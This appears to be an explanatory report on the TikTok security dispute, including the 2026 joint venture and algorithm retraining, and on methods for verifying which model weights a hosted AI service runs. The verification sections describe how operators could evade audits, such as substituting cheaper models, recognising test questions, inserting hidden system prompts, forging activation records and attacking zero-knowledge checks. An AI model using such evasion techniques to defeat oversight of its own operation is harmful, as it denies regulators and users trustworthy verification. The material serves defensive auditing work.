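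The exceptions for data were fairly broad. The draft divided users' information into three groups. ByteDance could freely receive public data, such as videos users had chosen to publish. It could also receive "excepted" data, which included certain defined fields, encrypted phone numbers and email addresses, and anything users had authorised TikTok to share with its affiliates. Many people accept an app's terms without reading them, so the amount of data authorised this way could have grown large. The remaining personal information was "protected", but ByteDance could still get some access to it under special protocols.

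The government never signed the draft. TikTok carried out parts of it voluntarily, in a programme called Project Texas. TikTok said it had set up the subsidiary, moved the American app to Oracle's cloud and given Oracle full access to the source code. It also said that Oracle and the subsidiary reviewed ByteDance's updates, and that the subsidiary approved every decision to promote or demote content in the US.

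### Two billion lines of code

The government's best-known objection was the amount of code. In a court declaration, David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, put it at about two billion lines and cited Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years. Senator Edward Markey (2026) repeated both figures in a letter to TikTok's new American operator. Newman's full reasoning is not public because his declaration is redacted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume II*.

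One reviewer reading 2,000 lines every working day would need about 4,000 years to get through the code, so finishing in the three years Oracle estimated would take more than 1,300 reviewers. Oracle must have assumed either a very large staff or, more likely, software that does most of the searching. TikTok's expert said that Oracle could speed up the review with standard industry methods, and pointed to the draft's 180-day deadline, which is about a sixth of Oracle's estimate. A fast review could still have been useful if it concentrated on the parts that rank videos or send data abroad, but inspectors who skip most of the code need a good reason to believe that the code they skip contains nothing important.

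The code also kept changing, because ByteDance's engineers, including some in China, continually developed the engine. A three-year review would have described old software unless inspectors kept up with the changes. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that supported the government in court, says earlier attempts to audit the app for vulnerabilities stalled because there was so much code.

The government also concluded that China could influence the app through its commercial features even if Oracle verified every line of code, which may have been a worse problem than the code's size. For example, heating lets staff promote a video. An inspector could confirm that the heating code works as intended, but staff could still use it to promote either a concert or propaganda. The inspector would have to examine each decision and the reasons for it, and a dishonest employee could invent a commercial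 reason.

Nor would reading the code reveal a bias in the trained weights, such as low scores for videos about Taiwan.

### Why the government rejected the plan

Apart from the amount of work, the officials who negotiated with TikTok had a more basic objection, which was that ByteDance would have kept developing the software, its executives could still have directed the American business, and some data would still have gone to China. The recommendation engine would have run on American servers, but TikTok's own witness said that ByteDance would "remain completely in control of developing the Source Code", including the code for that engine.

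The government also doubted the subsidiary's independence. It predicted that the American staff would not resist ByteDance's demands, even if they knew the Chinese government was behind those demands. Approving the senior managers might have helped, but those managers would have run a business that relied on ByteDance for its most important technology.

These doubts extended to the shut-down power, which TikTok called a "kill switch". The government could have used it if TikTok ran unreviewed code or broke the rules for protected data. TikTok's witness described it as a unilateral remedy on a scale not seen in any earlier CFIUS agreement. The government replied that it could not use the power simply because its own intelligence agencies saw a threat, and that it could not monitor TikTok well enough to know when the conditions were met.

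The government's second point is stronger than it may look. The power to close the app raises the penalty to the value of TikTok's whole American business, but it does not change the probability of detection. If that probability were 1%, the expected penalty would be 1% of the business's value. The probability would also have varied between violations. Oracle ran the servers and might well have noticed unreviewed code, but it would have been much less likely to notice an employee promoting a video on orders from abroad.

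TikTok had reasonable answers to some of the government's other claims. It said the current app could determine only a user's approximate location, and that it collected phone contacts only with users' consent and anonymised them. It also said its plan would anonymise data. The government accepted that the plan included this but thought someone could get around it. TikTok also complained that other companies with operations in China collect Americans' data, which is true but does little to show that TikTok's own safeguards would have worked.

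### Data outside the approved channels

Press reports suggested that data had already escaped the new controls. Forbes reported that ByteDance employees had misused American users' data even after TikTok created the subsidiary, and that recordings of internal meetings indicated ByteDance still had considerable control over it. A congressional committee collected other press reports, including one that ByteDance staff had used the app's data to track particular Americans' locations. The D.C. Circuit said its decision did not depend on these public reports.

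The judges relied more directly on former TikTok employees, who said that staff shared American users' data on internal communication systems that ByteDance employees in China could access. They also said that the subsidiary had several times approved sending American data to China. The subsidiary might have been too willing to approve requests, or it might have correctly applied the plan's exceptions. An outsider would need to see the requests and the reasons for each decision to tell which.

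Raw Story's *Insiders blow lid off 'sweetheart' deal TikTok reached with Trump DOJ* (2026), drawing on a New York Post article, reports a similar allegation from an unnamed former official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The official said investigators had found Americans' Social Security and bank account numbers on a messaging system, and that employees in China had accessed personal information there. The Justice Department's later lawsuit against TikTok did not include this finding, so no court has tested it.

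If these accounts are right, the main leak resembled the one through TikTok's helpdesk in the Irish case. An engineer can paste a user's record into a chat to explain a fault without defeating any access controls on the main database, so the monitor also has to watch the chat and any other tool that staff in the two countries use to work together. Project Texas left many such connections in place because TikTok's American and global teams depended on each other.

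### What the courts decided

In April 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to give up control of the American app by 19 January 2025, or US companies would have to stop distributing it. TikTok argued that this violated the constitutional right to free speech, and that the draft agreement would have protected national security while interfering less with speech. Under the strictest test that American courts use for restrictions on speech, the government must show that a milder measure would not work about as well. The D.C. Circuit assumed that this test applied and upheld the law in December 2024.

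The judges accepted that the draft agreement would have reduced the government's concerns "to some extent", and they did not find that Oracle's review would fail. They treated the remaining disagreements, such as whether the code review would be good enough, as matters of judgement about national security. They said the outcome would be the same even if they settled every supposed dispute of fact in TikTok's favour. As in the *Pacific Networks* case, they would not second-guess officials who said they could neither monitor the company nor trust it. The ruling is therefore fairly weak evidence about what a well-equipped inspector could have achieved, though it is good evidence of how much proof an American court will demand from the government.

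Neither side in the case could prove much. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the US, but said that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands. The judges found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content on China's orders. They added that the lack of evidence from the US might only reflect the government's limited ability to monitor the app. This is a fair point, but it means that even years without evidence of manipulation would not have cleared TikTok. A company in that position needs monitoring that both sides agree would detect manipulation.

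In January 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The justices considered the risk from data collection sufficient on its own to justify the law, so they did not have to decide whether fear of a manipulated algorithm would also have justified it.

The app kept running because President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement. The government hesitated for a year to enforce a law that the Supreme Court had upheld, so it might have found the old draft's shut-down power just as hard to use against an app with 170 million users over a breach of contract.

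### The joint venture of January 2026

Under the 2024 law, the app could continue operating after a "qualified divestiture". This required the President to determine that a foreign adversary would no longer control the American app and that the sale ruled out any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

Fortune (2025) reported in December that TikTok had signed agreements with Oracle, Silver Lake (an American investment firm) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investment company). The deal closed in January 2026. The three firms together hold 45% of the new TikTok USDS Joint Venture, and ByteDance holds 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law would treat the venture as under foreign control. Americans own most of the shares and hold most of the board seats.

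ByteDance kept part of the American business. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* says some American staff moved to TT Commerce & Global Services, a separate company that ByteDance still owns.

ByteDance did not sell the recommendation algorithm either. It licensed it to the venture. The Internet Governance Project (2025) had expected something of this kind, because it saw only one solution that fitted both governments' statements: Beijing would review the export of the algorithm and might then authorise it. The resulting arrangement differs from the 2022 draft in several ways:

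| | Draft agreement, 2022 | Joint venture, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the American operation | ByteDance | Mostly American investors, with 19.9% for ByteDance |
| Source of the algorithm | ByteDance develops it | ByteDance licenses it, and the venture retrains it |
| Code review | Oracle | The venture's staff, with help from Oracle |
| Oracle's position | Host and inspector | Host, assistant inspector and part-owner |

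The change of owner addresses the government's doubts about the subsidiary. American investors have much less reason than ByteDance to carry out an order from Beijing, and their managers would face American courts. But the inspection may have become less independent, because the venture now reviews software that its own business depends on, and the outside firm helping it will lose money if the review finds a reason to take the app offline.

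Critics say the licence breaks the law's ban on cooperation over the algorithm. FDD cites Justice Neil Gorsuch's remark in the Supreme Court case that the law prevents any US entity from cooperating with ByteDance on operating such an algorithm. Markey considers the licence exactly the kind of continuing relationship that Congress wanted to end. He had opposed the law and tried to keep TikTok online, so hostility to the app is unlikely to explain his criticism.

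How well the venture can review the code depends heavily on whether ByteDance handed over one copy or will keep sending updates, which Markey asked about in May 2026. With a single copy, the venture's reviewers could start with the most dangerous parts and work through the rest over several years, and ByteDance could add nothing in the meantime. With regular updates, ByteDance gets a new opportunity to insert harmful code each time. Markey gives the example of a malicious change to the algorithm hidden in an urgent security patch, which the venture would have little time to examine.

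Markey also asked whether the venture had finished reviewing the original code, which models it would retrain, and what data would flow back to ByteDance. In a separate letter to Oracle, Markey (2026) wrote that the company had refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing. He asked whether Oracle's own employees would read the code or only confirm that the venture had read it. He requested answers to both letters by 18 June.

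### What retraining removes and what it leaves

Retraining is the only safeguard in the deal aimed at the model itself. Code review can't replace it, because if ByteDance had trained the ranking models to bury certain videos, the bias would be in the weights. If the venture discards those weights and trains new ones from random starting values on records it controls, any bias that existed only in the old weights disappears without anyone having to find it.

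But companies also use "retraining" to mean fine-tuning an existing model, which gives weaker protection. Fine-tuning mainly corrects behaviour that comes up often in the new data. If the old model buried videos about one politician in the week before an election, fine-tuning it on a few months of ordinary American viewing records might hardly change that.

Even an entirely new ranking model works alongside other parts that may come from ByteDance. Suppose the engine predicts how many seconds a user will watch a video, then multiplies this by a quality score between 0 and 1 from a second model, which ByteDance trained. A video about Taiwan would hold the user for 40 seconds but has a quality score of 0.5, so its total is 20. A cooking video would hold the same user for only 25 seconds but has a quality score of 1, so it ranks higher, with a total of 25. If the venture retrains the first model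 and the prediction for the Taiwan video rises to 42 seconds, its total is 21, which is still below the cooking video's.

A reviewer reading the code would see an ordinary multiplication by a quality score. Someone would have to test the second model on many videos to find the problem, or the venture would have to retrain that model too. So it matters how many models the venture retrains, and whether they include those that classify videos, select candidates and moderate content.

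The viewing records can also carry an old bias into a new model. If the previous engine rarely showed videos about Taiwan, the records contain few examples of Americans watching them, and a model trained on those records may rank such videos low without any instruction to do so. The venture could reduce this effect by showing some users a random selection for a while and training on what they watch, although this would make the feed slightly worse.

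Training on American data does not prevent later manipulation either. Staff could still promote or hold back individual videos, a new filtering rule could override the ranking, and an update could replace the retrained weights. To verify the safeguard, an outsider would need to know what the venture retrained, from which starting point, on which records, and whether the resulting models are the ones now choosing videos. Technical methods can help establish some of this, but Markey found that the venture had disclosed little beyond its original announcement and had given no timetable.

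### The letter behind the Justice Department's opinion

In 2026 the White House wanted to know whether federal employees could use TikTok on their work phones. A December 2022 law had banned "the social networking service TikTok" from government devices, along with any successor developed or provided by ByteDance or an entity it owned. On 16 July, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the government legal advice, concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that the ban did not cover the new version.

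The lawyers interpreted "owned" to mean a controlling stake, which 19.9% is not. They also concluded that ByteDance had not developed the app, reasoning that it would be wrong to attribute the current codebase to ByteDance because the venture was "retraining, testing, and updating" the recommendation algorithm on American data.

This last step mixes up weights and code. Retraining changes a model's weights, but the venture could retrain every model in the app and still run the code it licensed from ByteDance. The reference to updating may mean the venture's engineers have also rewritten some of the code, though it is unclear from the opinion how much.

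The opinion's facts about the venture's safeguards come from a single letter, dated 6 March 2026, by AnnaLou Tirol, the venture's general counsel. Tirol wrote that the venture operates independently of ByteDance and protects sensitive data in Oracle's cloud, and that outside cybersecurity experts audit and certify its programme. Four days later, the lawyers advised the White House that Tirol's statements showed the app posed none of the risks behind the ban. The opinion mentions no government inspection and quotes no auditor's report, although the lawyers acknowledged that different facts could have called their reading of the law into question.

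The letter is better evidence than a similar assurance from ByteDance in Beijing, because an American lawyer who deliberately misled the White House in writing would take a serious personal risk. But a general counsel depends on what engineers report and can be honestly mistaken, as TikTok may have been when it assured the Irish regulator about storage.

The wording also does not rule out indirect access. Tirol wrote that ByteDance's external systems and staff may not "directly" access or retrieve data from the secure environment. An American employee who copied a user's record into a shared chat would give ByteDance indirect access, much as the former employees had described. The lawyers concluded from these restrictions that the app would protect government information from leaks to ByteDance, but the opinion does not describe how the venture enforces them, and a prohibition alone does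 not show that the information would be protected.

On 10 August, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) lifted the device ban. Russell Vought heads the White House budget office, which had issued the instructions for carrying out the ban. His three-sentence memorandum cites only the Justice Department's opinion, which allows agencies to keep TikTok off their devices for other reasons, such as productivity.

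### Whether ownership was the concern all along

Some commentators concluded that the security case had never been serious. In *Bytedance stories*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick, Bode and Gellis point out that ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake and that Americans kept using the same app officials had called dangerous. *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, cites experts who think the earlier restrictions depended largely on ownership and geopolitics.

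They are right about ownership, but the government never hid that ownership was its concern. It told the D.C. Circuit that the danger came from China's power over ByteDance, and the judges noted that the videos on the app could stay the same after a sale. Ownership can also be a real security concern. If officials can't check what an operator does, it makes sense for them to care a great deal about who can give it orders. Whether the same program is acceptable may therefore depend on who owns it.

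The reversal is harder to defend because ByteDance's influence never depended only on its shares. Officials had rejected the 2022 draft largely because ByteDance would continue to write the code. The public evidence does not settle whether ByteDance still supplies updates under the licence. If it does, it keeps much of that influence whatever its stake. If it supplied one copy and the venture now develops the software alone, the sale solved more of the problem than the critics admit.

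### A judge asks for reasons

The government made a similar argument, that the company had changed, in a children's privacy case, with less success. In August 2026 TikTok and ByteDance agreed to pay $300 million to settle the Justice Department's claims. *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that they would pay another $100 million if a court ended a 2019 consent decree, a court-approved settlement between the FTC and Musical.ly. Raw Story reported that the decree required independent monitoring of TikTok's data practices and that the new settlement had removed this requirement. A senior Justice Department official defended the deal by saying that TikTok had new owners and had significantly changed how it handled data.

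The report that the duty had ended was premature, because the settlement needed a judge's approval. George Wu, a federal judge in Los Angeles, wrote that without further details he could not determine whether ending the decree suited the claimed change in circumstances. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that he rejected the settlement on 21 September. According to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*, he said he would not end the decree just because the Justice Department asked, and that the department had given him no information about why he should.

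The ruling left the monitoring duty in place, but the case concerned data about children under 13. A monitor checking how TikTok handles that data would not necessarily learn anything about who controls the recommendation engine.

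## Checking which weights are held and served

An outsider who wants to know whether TikTok's retrained models are the ones now choosing videos needs to establish both which weights the company holds and which weights its computers use. A hash easily settles the first question. The second is much harder because the models' outputs give only indirect evidence of the weights, but researchers have developed several ways to use that evidence.

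### Depositing weights, or only their hash

Suppose the hospital company's model has 400 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, so the file takes up 800 gigabytes. A computer that reads two gigabytes a second can calculate the file's 64-character hash in about seven minutes.

Any change to the file alters the hash, even one most users would consider harmless. Operators often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights to compress it. At four bits per weight, the same model takes up 200 gigabytes and runs on fewer chips, and its answers are usually similar but not identical. Saving the unrounded weights in another file format changes the hash too. The company therefore has to publish a hash for every version it uses, and a regulator who finds an unlisted hash on a server can't tell from the hash whether somebody rounded the weights or retrained them.

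A regulator with access to the original file can check whether rounding explains how the compressed file differs from it. If the company rounded every weight to the nearest tenth, a weight of 0.5137 should have become 0.5, so rounding would not explain a 0.9 in that position. This check is one advantage of depositing the whole file with a neutral holder (weight escrow) over publishing its hash. The holder can also run the model, which several of the methods below require.

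Either arrangement lets an inspector compare a later copy with the one the company committed to. Neither shows that this copy answers the hospitals.

### When the home government forbids the deposit

A company may also need its government's permission to deposit its weights abroad. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register before they transfer a listed technology to a foreign owner or license it for use abroad.

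According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft requires a company to have a licence for the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions: its training took at least 10^26 operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. A model trained on what China classes as "important data" would also need a licence, whatever its size, and the draft prohibits exporting one trained on "core data". The hospital company's model is well below the size limit, but its medical training data might still bring it under the rules.

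Technology that is already public is exempt from the controls. 荣 names three Chinese models above the size limit: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. The published versions of the first two are exempt, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the controls apply to it. Escrow would be most useful for closed models, which the exemption does not cover, because anyone can already download and hash a public model.

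The draft does not seem to have been written with escrow in mind. The commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), told journalists that the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. By that test, giving a foreign holder the weights of a restricted closed model would probably count as an export, but publishing their hash probably would not. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad also counts, although the ministry offers automatic licences in lower-risk cases, such as a company using its own cloud there. A Chinese company might therefore find it easier to put the model on its own servers in the hospitals' country, where inspectors can visit, than to give a copy to a neutral holder.

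Under the draft, selling access through an API, an app or a website does not count as an export. A company therefore needs no permission to offer the kind of service that reveals the least to a foreign verifier, but does need it for arrangements that would reveal more. China may later restrict this access too. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that the authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

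It is too early to say how strict the licensing will be. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state media, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licences. Both were giving the technology to users, which the government says it wants to encourage. It might treat a secret deposit for a foreign regulator differently.

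### Testing the answers

Statistical tests on a service's answers need the least access of any method, because the auditor only needs to ask questions, as any customer can. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The auditor asks the service and a trusted copy of the claimed model the same questions, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source.

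The test needs a measure of how alike two answers are. One simple measure is the share of positions at which they have the same character. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 40% of positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If one model wrote both sets, an answer from the copy and an answer from the service should also agree at about 40%. If they agree at only 30%, the auditor calculates a gap of

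40% + 40% − 2 × 30% = 20%

Some gap will appear by chance. To estimate its usual size, the auditor can repeatedly combine the two sets, split them at random and recalculate the gap. If the original gap is larger than nearly all of these, there is reason for suspicion. Gao and colleagues also published a million answers from five models so that others could develop better tests.

A related test by Zhu and colleagues needs only one answer per question from the service, which makes it cheaper and harder to notice. The auditor uses the trusted copy to generate about 100 answers to each question, then ranks the service's answer among them by how typical each is of the model. Every rank is equally likely if the service runs the claimed model, so if its answers keep ranking near one end, it probably runs something else.

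Both tests assume that the service uses the same settings as the trusted copy. Honest services often don't, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how much this matters. With a sample size of 80, its audit flagged these changes:

| What the service changed | Share of audits that flagged it |
|---|---|
| A different underlying model | 78% |
| Slightly more or less randomness | 8% |
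| Much more randomness | 30% |
| No randomness at all | 60% |
| Reasoning effort, from lowest to highest or the reverse | 61% |

The audit handles small changes in randomness well. But when a service changed only how long its model thinks before answering, the audit flagged it almost as often as a service that had swapped the model. The audit also estimates how much of the traffic comes from another model. This estimate was much lower for the change in effort (0.14) than for a swap (0.53), so an auditor who considers it alongside the flag can distinguish the two cases better. Customers may still want the alarm when an operator quietly reduces effort to save money, because they get less than they paid for even though the operator's claim about the weights is true.

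Partial substitution is harder to detect. An operator that sends a tenth of its requests to a model costing a tenth as much saves 9% of its computing bill, and nine out of ten answers are genuine. *API-TAIL* therefore describes small shares as the most economically relevant case. Its tests on partial substitution had mixed results. The substitute is often a closely related model, such as the previous release or a smaller version from the same family.

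Cai and colleagues analysed several ways a provider could get past an audit. Besides recognising test questions, it could use compressed weights, mix in answers from a substitute model at random, or disclose less information with each answer. Citing this work, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) concludes that audits based only on output often perform poorly against realistic substitution. It proposes also examining the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show to users. These would give the auditor slightly more evidence, though the provider produces them too.

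The auditor can draw its sample from the hospitals' own records, so that the company has no test questions to recognise. This works because the calculation in *API-TAIL* can be applied to any returned text, including answers that the hospitals received weeks ago. The auditor still needs to know what system prompt the company claims to use, since an honest prompt also shifts the answers.

Output tests look for a difference across many answers, so they can catch an operator that lies about which model it runs to save money. They would almost certainly miss a service that runs the right model but mishandles five answers about a government minister.

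### Repeating the computation

A verifier with a copy of the weights can go beyond comparing writing styles by running the claimed model on a request the service has answered and checking whether the results match. But the results often differ even when the service ran the claimed model.

One reason is that computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, −1,000 and 0.4 in that order, it gets 0.4. If it adds the last two first, it gets −999.6, which it rounds to −1,000, and the total is 0. A model does a huge number of additions for every word, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. In some models, the other requests can also affect which parts of the network process a given word.

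These errors are tiny, but they sometimes change which of two almost equally good words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model was given the same input 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness and produced 80 different answers. Special software can remove the variation if the model, the program and the chip all stay the same, and the verifier can then demand an exact match. An operator with several kinds of chip or heavily optimised software may be unable or unwilling to work this way.

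In most schemes, the verifier therefore checks the service's finished answer instead of generating a new one. It feeds the request and the answer into its own copy of the model and checks each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it, so one early difference can't spoil the rest of the comparison. This is often three to five times as fast as generating an answer, because a computer can process all the tokens of a finished text at once instead of writing them one by one.

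One family of methods compares the model's activations, the intermediate results passed from layer to layer. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the operator records the largest activations near the end of the computation and their positions, and packs them into a short code. The verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with the recorded ones. Computers store these numbers as leading digits and an exponent, in a form like 3.14 × 10². *TOPLOC* accepts the answer if few exponents differ and the average difference in the leading digits is small enough.

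Karvonen and colleagues found two weaknesses in this approach. The single threshold that *TOPLOC* uses for all models is too loose to catch small changes such as quantisation. The code also shows only that the genuine model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it, a difference that would matter a great deal to a regulator worried about biased advice. Codes of this kind typically take 5 to 20 bytes per token, so if the hospitals' million monthly answers average 500 tokens each, the company would have to store 2.5 to 10 gigabytes a month, which it could easily afford.

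The main method in *DiFR* checks the text a model generates. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score. Many services then add a random number to each score and choose the token with the highest total. A starting value called a seed determines the whole sequence of random numbers, so a verifier who knows the seed can add the same numbers and should nearly always choose the same token.

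For example, suppose the verifier's copy gives these totals for the next word in an answer about pain relief:

- ibuprofen: 2.30
- paracetamol: 2.27
- the owner's drug: 0.70

If the service wrote "paracetamol", the gap is 2.30 − 2.27 = 0.03, which rounding errors could easily explain. If it wrote the owner's drug, the gap is 1.60, which rounding errors almost certainly could not explain. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens, capping each one so that a single extreme value does not dominate. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they did not, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives, so the operator has very little freedom to write anything else.

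To decide how large an average gap is acceptable, the verifier runs the model on trusted machines in every configuration it would allow and records the gaps. It then flags any service whose average gap falls outside the recorded range. Karvonen and colleagues tried to detect a model whose weights had been compressed to four bits. With 300 tokens of output, less than a page of text, the compressed model scored worse than the claimed model in more than 99.9% of comparisons. A variant of the test that uses activations needed only two tokens.

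Allowing more kinds of chip makes the test less sensitive, because honest results vary more. When the researchers mixed two types of chip, the test still needed only a few thousand tokens to catch every deviation they tried with Llama 3.1 8B. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same mixture made a small increase in randomness hard to detect. A regulator can avoid this by making the company declare its chips and calibrating the test on those.

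The method also catches honest mistakes, which are probably more common than fraud. When the developer of Kimi K2 checked other companies that offered the model, some companies' tool-calling behavior matched the reference version only 61% to 72% of the time. Anthropic has disclosed that a bug in its service degraded answers for weeks before anyone found it.

Recomputation can also expose a hidden system prompt. The verifier runs the model with the company's declared instructions. If the company secretly added a line favouring the owner's drug, the service's output will include words that are unlikely under the declared instructions. A single drug name may barely change an average over 300 tokens, but Karvonen and colleagues also describe scores that give more weight to rare, large gaps.

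Rare violations are less of an obstacle here than for most methods, because the verifier may not need to sample. Checking a text is three to five times as fast as writing it, so a regulator could recheck all of the hospitals' million monthly requests, including the five answers about the minister, with perhaps a fifth to a third of the computing power that the company used to answer them. But a regulator with the weights and that much computing power could nearly run the service itself, which would remove the untrusted operator. Most verifiers would do better to recheck every request in a few sensitive categories and a random sample of the rest.

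This method has three conditions. First, someone the verifier trusts must have the weights, so a government that blocks the deposit also blocks this method, unless both sides can agree on a machine inside the company's country. Second, the company must not be free to choose the seed, or it could try different seeds until the model produced the answer it wanted. Third, the verifier must read what the hospitals' staff typed. The verifier could run the check on the hospitals' premises and report only the scores, but then the company would have to let its weights into the building.

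### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof of inference avoids the first condition. The operator sends an answer with a short proof that anyone can check. The proof shows that a model with the committed weights produced this answer to this request, and it reveals nothing else about the weights. The operator could fake the proof only by breaking the underlying cryptography.

*NanoZK* (2026) describes such a system for an auditor who might be a regulator, a hired firm or an ordinary user. The auditor sees the commitment, the request and the answer. If the company ran weights other than the ones it committed to, the proof does not match the commitment. The company's trade secrets stay safe, and controlling its own building and machines does not help it cheat. Patients gain no privacy from the company, though, because it must read each request to answer it.

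The difficulty is that proofs take a long time to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. Another system, zkLLM, takes 986 seconds to prepare the commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, with a separate proof for each token, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days to prepare and 18 days to prove. In a 2026 paper, Anchuri and colleagues ran zkLLM on a consumer graphics card with a model of 7 billion weights. A proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check.

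The hospital company's model is 57 times the size of the one in that test. If proving time grew in proportion, each proof would take more than six hours. No company could do this for every request, but one might be able to do it for a few that the regulator picks afterwards. That would deter a company that cheats constantly but not one that cheats once in a thousand answers.

The proof also shows only that the company used weights that match the committed hash. An auditor who has never seen those weights has to trust someone else's account of what they are. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) reports a successful attack on zero-knowledge checks of this kind, so a verifier should not treat a valid proof as conclusive without independent evidence about the committed model.

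### Spot checks inside the computation

Anchuri and colleagues give up the certainty of a full proof in exchange for speed. Their scheme relies on the fact that every activation in a neural network follows from a few others by simple arithmetic. In the toy spam filter, the stranger's email must score 2. If an operator claims that the score was 5, anyone who knows the weights and the inputs can see that this is false. A large model contains an enormous number of such steps, and the verifier checks a small random selection:

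1. When training ends, the company publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. For each request, it sends the answer with a second commitment, which covers every activation in the computation.
3. The verifier replies with a random number.
4. This number picks out a path through the network. It starts at one of the final results, moves to a randomly chosen activation that fed into it, and continues back to the request itself.
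5. The company reveals the activations along this path, everything that fed into them, and the weights involved.
6. The verifier repeats the arithmetic at each step and rejects the answer if any step is wrong.

To be able to reveal a few values without sending the rest, the company hashes each piece of the record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is the commitment. To reveal one piece out of a million, the company sends it with 20 other hashes, which the verifier uses to recalculate the last hash and check that it matches the commitment.

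As when a verifier samples requests from a record, the company has to commit before it learns what the verifier will check.

Checking individual steps at random would be simpler, but it works badly because related models do almost the same thing in their early layers and differ more in later ones. A random check in an early layer would often pass even if the answer came from the wrong model. A path always includes the later layers, and it ends at the request, which the company cannot alter because the hospital wrote it.

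In tests with two versions of Llama-2-7B, one of them fine-tuned for conversation, the differences grew from about 0.01 in the first layers to 0.27 in the last, and the researchers could tell the versions apart by checking random paths. They then tried to forge activations to fit the genuine weights. They checked about 3.5 million paths through these forgeries, and none came closer than 0.37 to the correct values. A successful forgery would need a figure near zero.

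The company's part, committing to the computation, took 5.8 milliseconds, which is tens of thousands of times faster than with zkLLM on the same machine. Checking the proof took about 12 milliseconds. The proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, but a regulator that checked 4,603 requests a month would receive only about 16 gigabytes.

The scheme has two drawbacks that the full proof avoids. Each check reveals some of the company's weights, so thousands of checks could expose a good part of a secret model. Anchuri and colleagues discuss preventing this with a zero-knowledge layer, which would make the scheme slower. The guarantee is also weaker, because an operator that falsifies the record without running another model may have to change very little of it. One path then has at most a 1 in N chance of finding the change, where N is the number of activations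 in the widest layer. With N = 4,096, the verifier would need to check about 18,900 paths through a single answer for a 99% chance of finding it.

For this more determined opponent, the paper describes a second protocol, in which two servers run the model on the same request. If they give the same answer, the client accepts it. If they disagree, the client looks for the step where their computations diverge. It asks both servers for a commitment to their state halfway through. If the commitments match, the divergence is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The client keeps halving the range until one step is left, then runs that step itself to see which server got it wrong. A computation with a billion steps takes about 30 rounds.

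This method catches any false answer, however small the change, if at least one of the two servers is honest. The client doesn't need to know which one, so the method is unusually suitable for rivals. The Chinese company could run one server and an American host the other, and a hospital that trusted neither could settle a dispute by checking one small piece of arithmetic. Both servers would need software that rounds in exactly the same way, or they would constantly disagree even when nobody was cheating. The American host would also need the weights, which the company or its government may refuse to hand over.

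### Comparing the methods

The operators in the last column are the four described earlier: careless, lying to save money, deceptive and state-backed.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Error rates | Most determined operator it resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights file | The file on the server | Minutes of computing | Practically none, but says nothing about which file answers requests | Careless |
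| Output tests | Answers, and a copy of the model or sample answers from it | Tens to hundreds of questions | 78% of full swaps caught with a sample of 80; 33% to 100% of 10% swaps caught with 200 questions; up to about 8% false alarms | Lying to save money |
| Recomputation (*DiFR*) | Weights, requests, settings and seed | A fifth to a third of the original computing for each answer checked | Separates four-bit compression from honest runs more than 99.9% of the time with 300 tokens | State-backed, for the answers checked |
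| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the weights | Minutes to weeks per answer, even for small models | Negligible in theory, though one attack has succeeded | State-backed, if the commitment is sound |
| Random paths | A commitment, and some weights at each check | Milliseconds, and 3.4 megabytes per check | No misses with clearly different models; at best 1 in N per path against arbitrary forgery | Lying to save money |
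| Two servers | A second server with the weights | At least twice the computing | None, if one server is honest and both round alike | State-backed, if the second server is independent |

Recomputation ranks high because it starts from the text the hospitals received. A state that controls the company's building can stage an inspection or corrupt a log, but it can't change an answer already in a hospital's files. It can still prevent recomputation by denying the verifier the weights.

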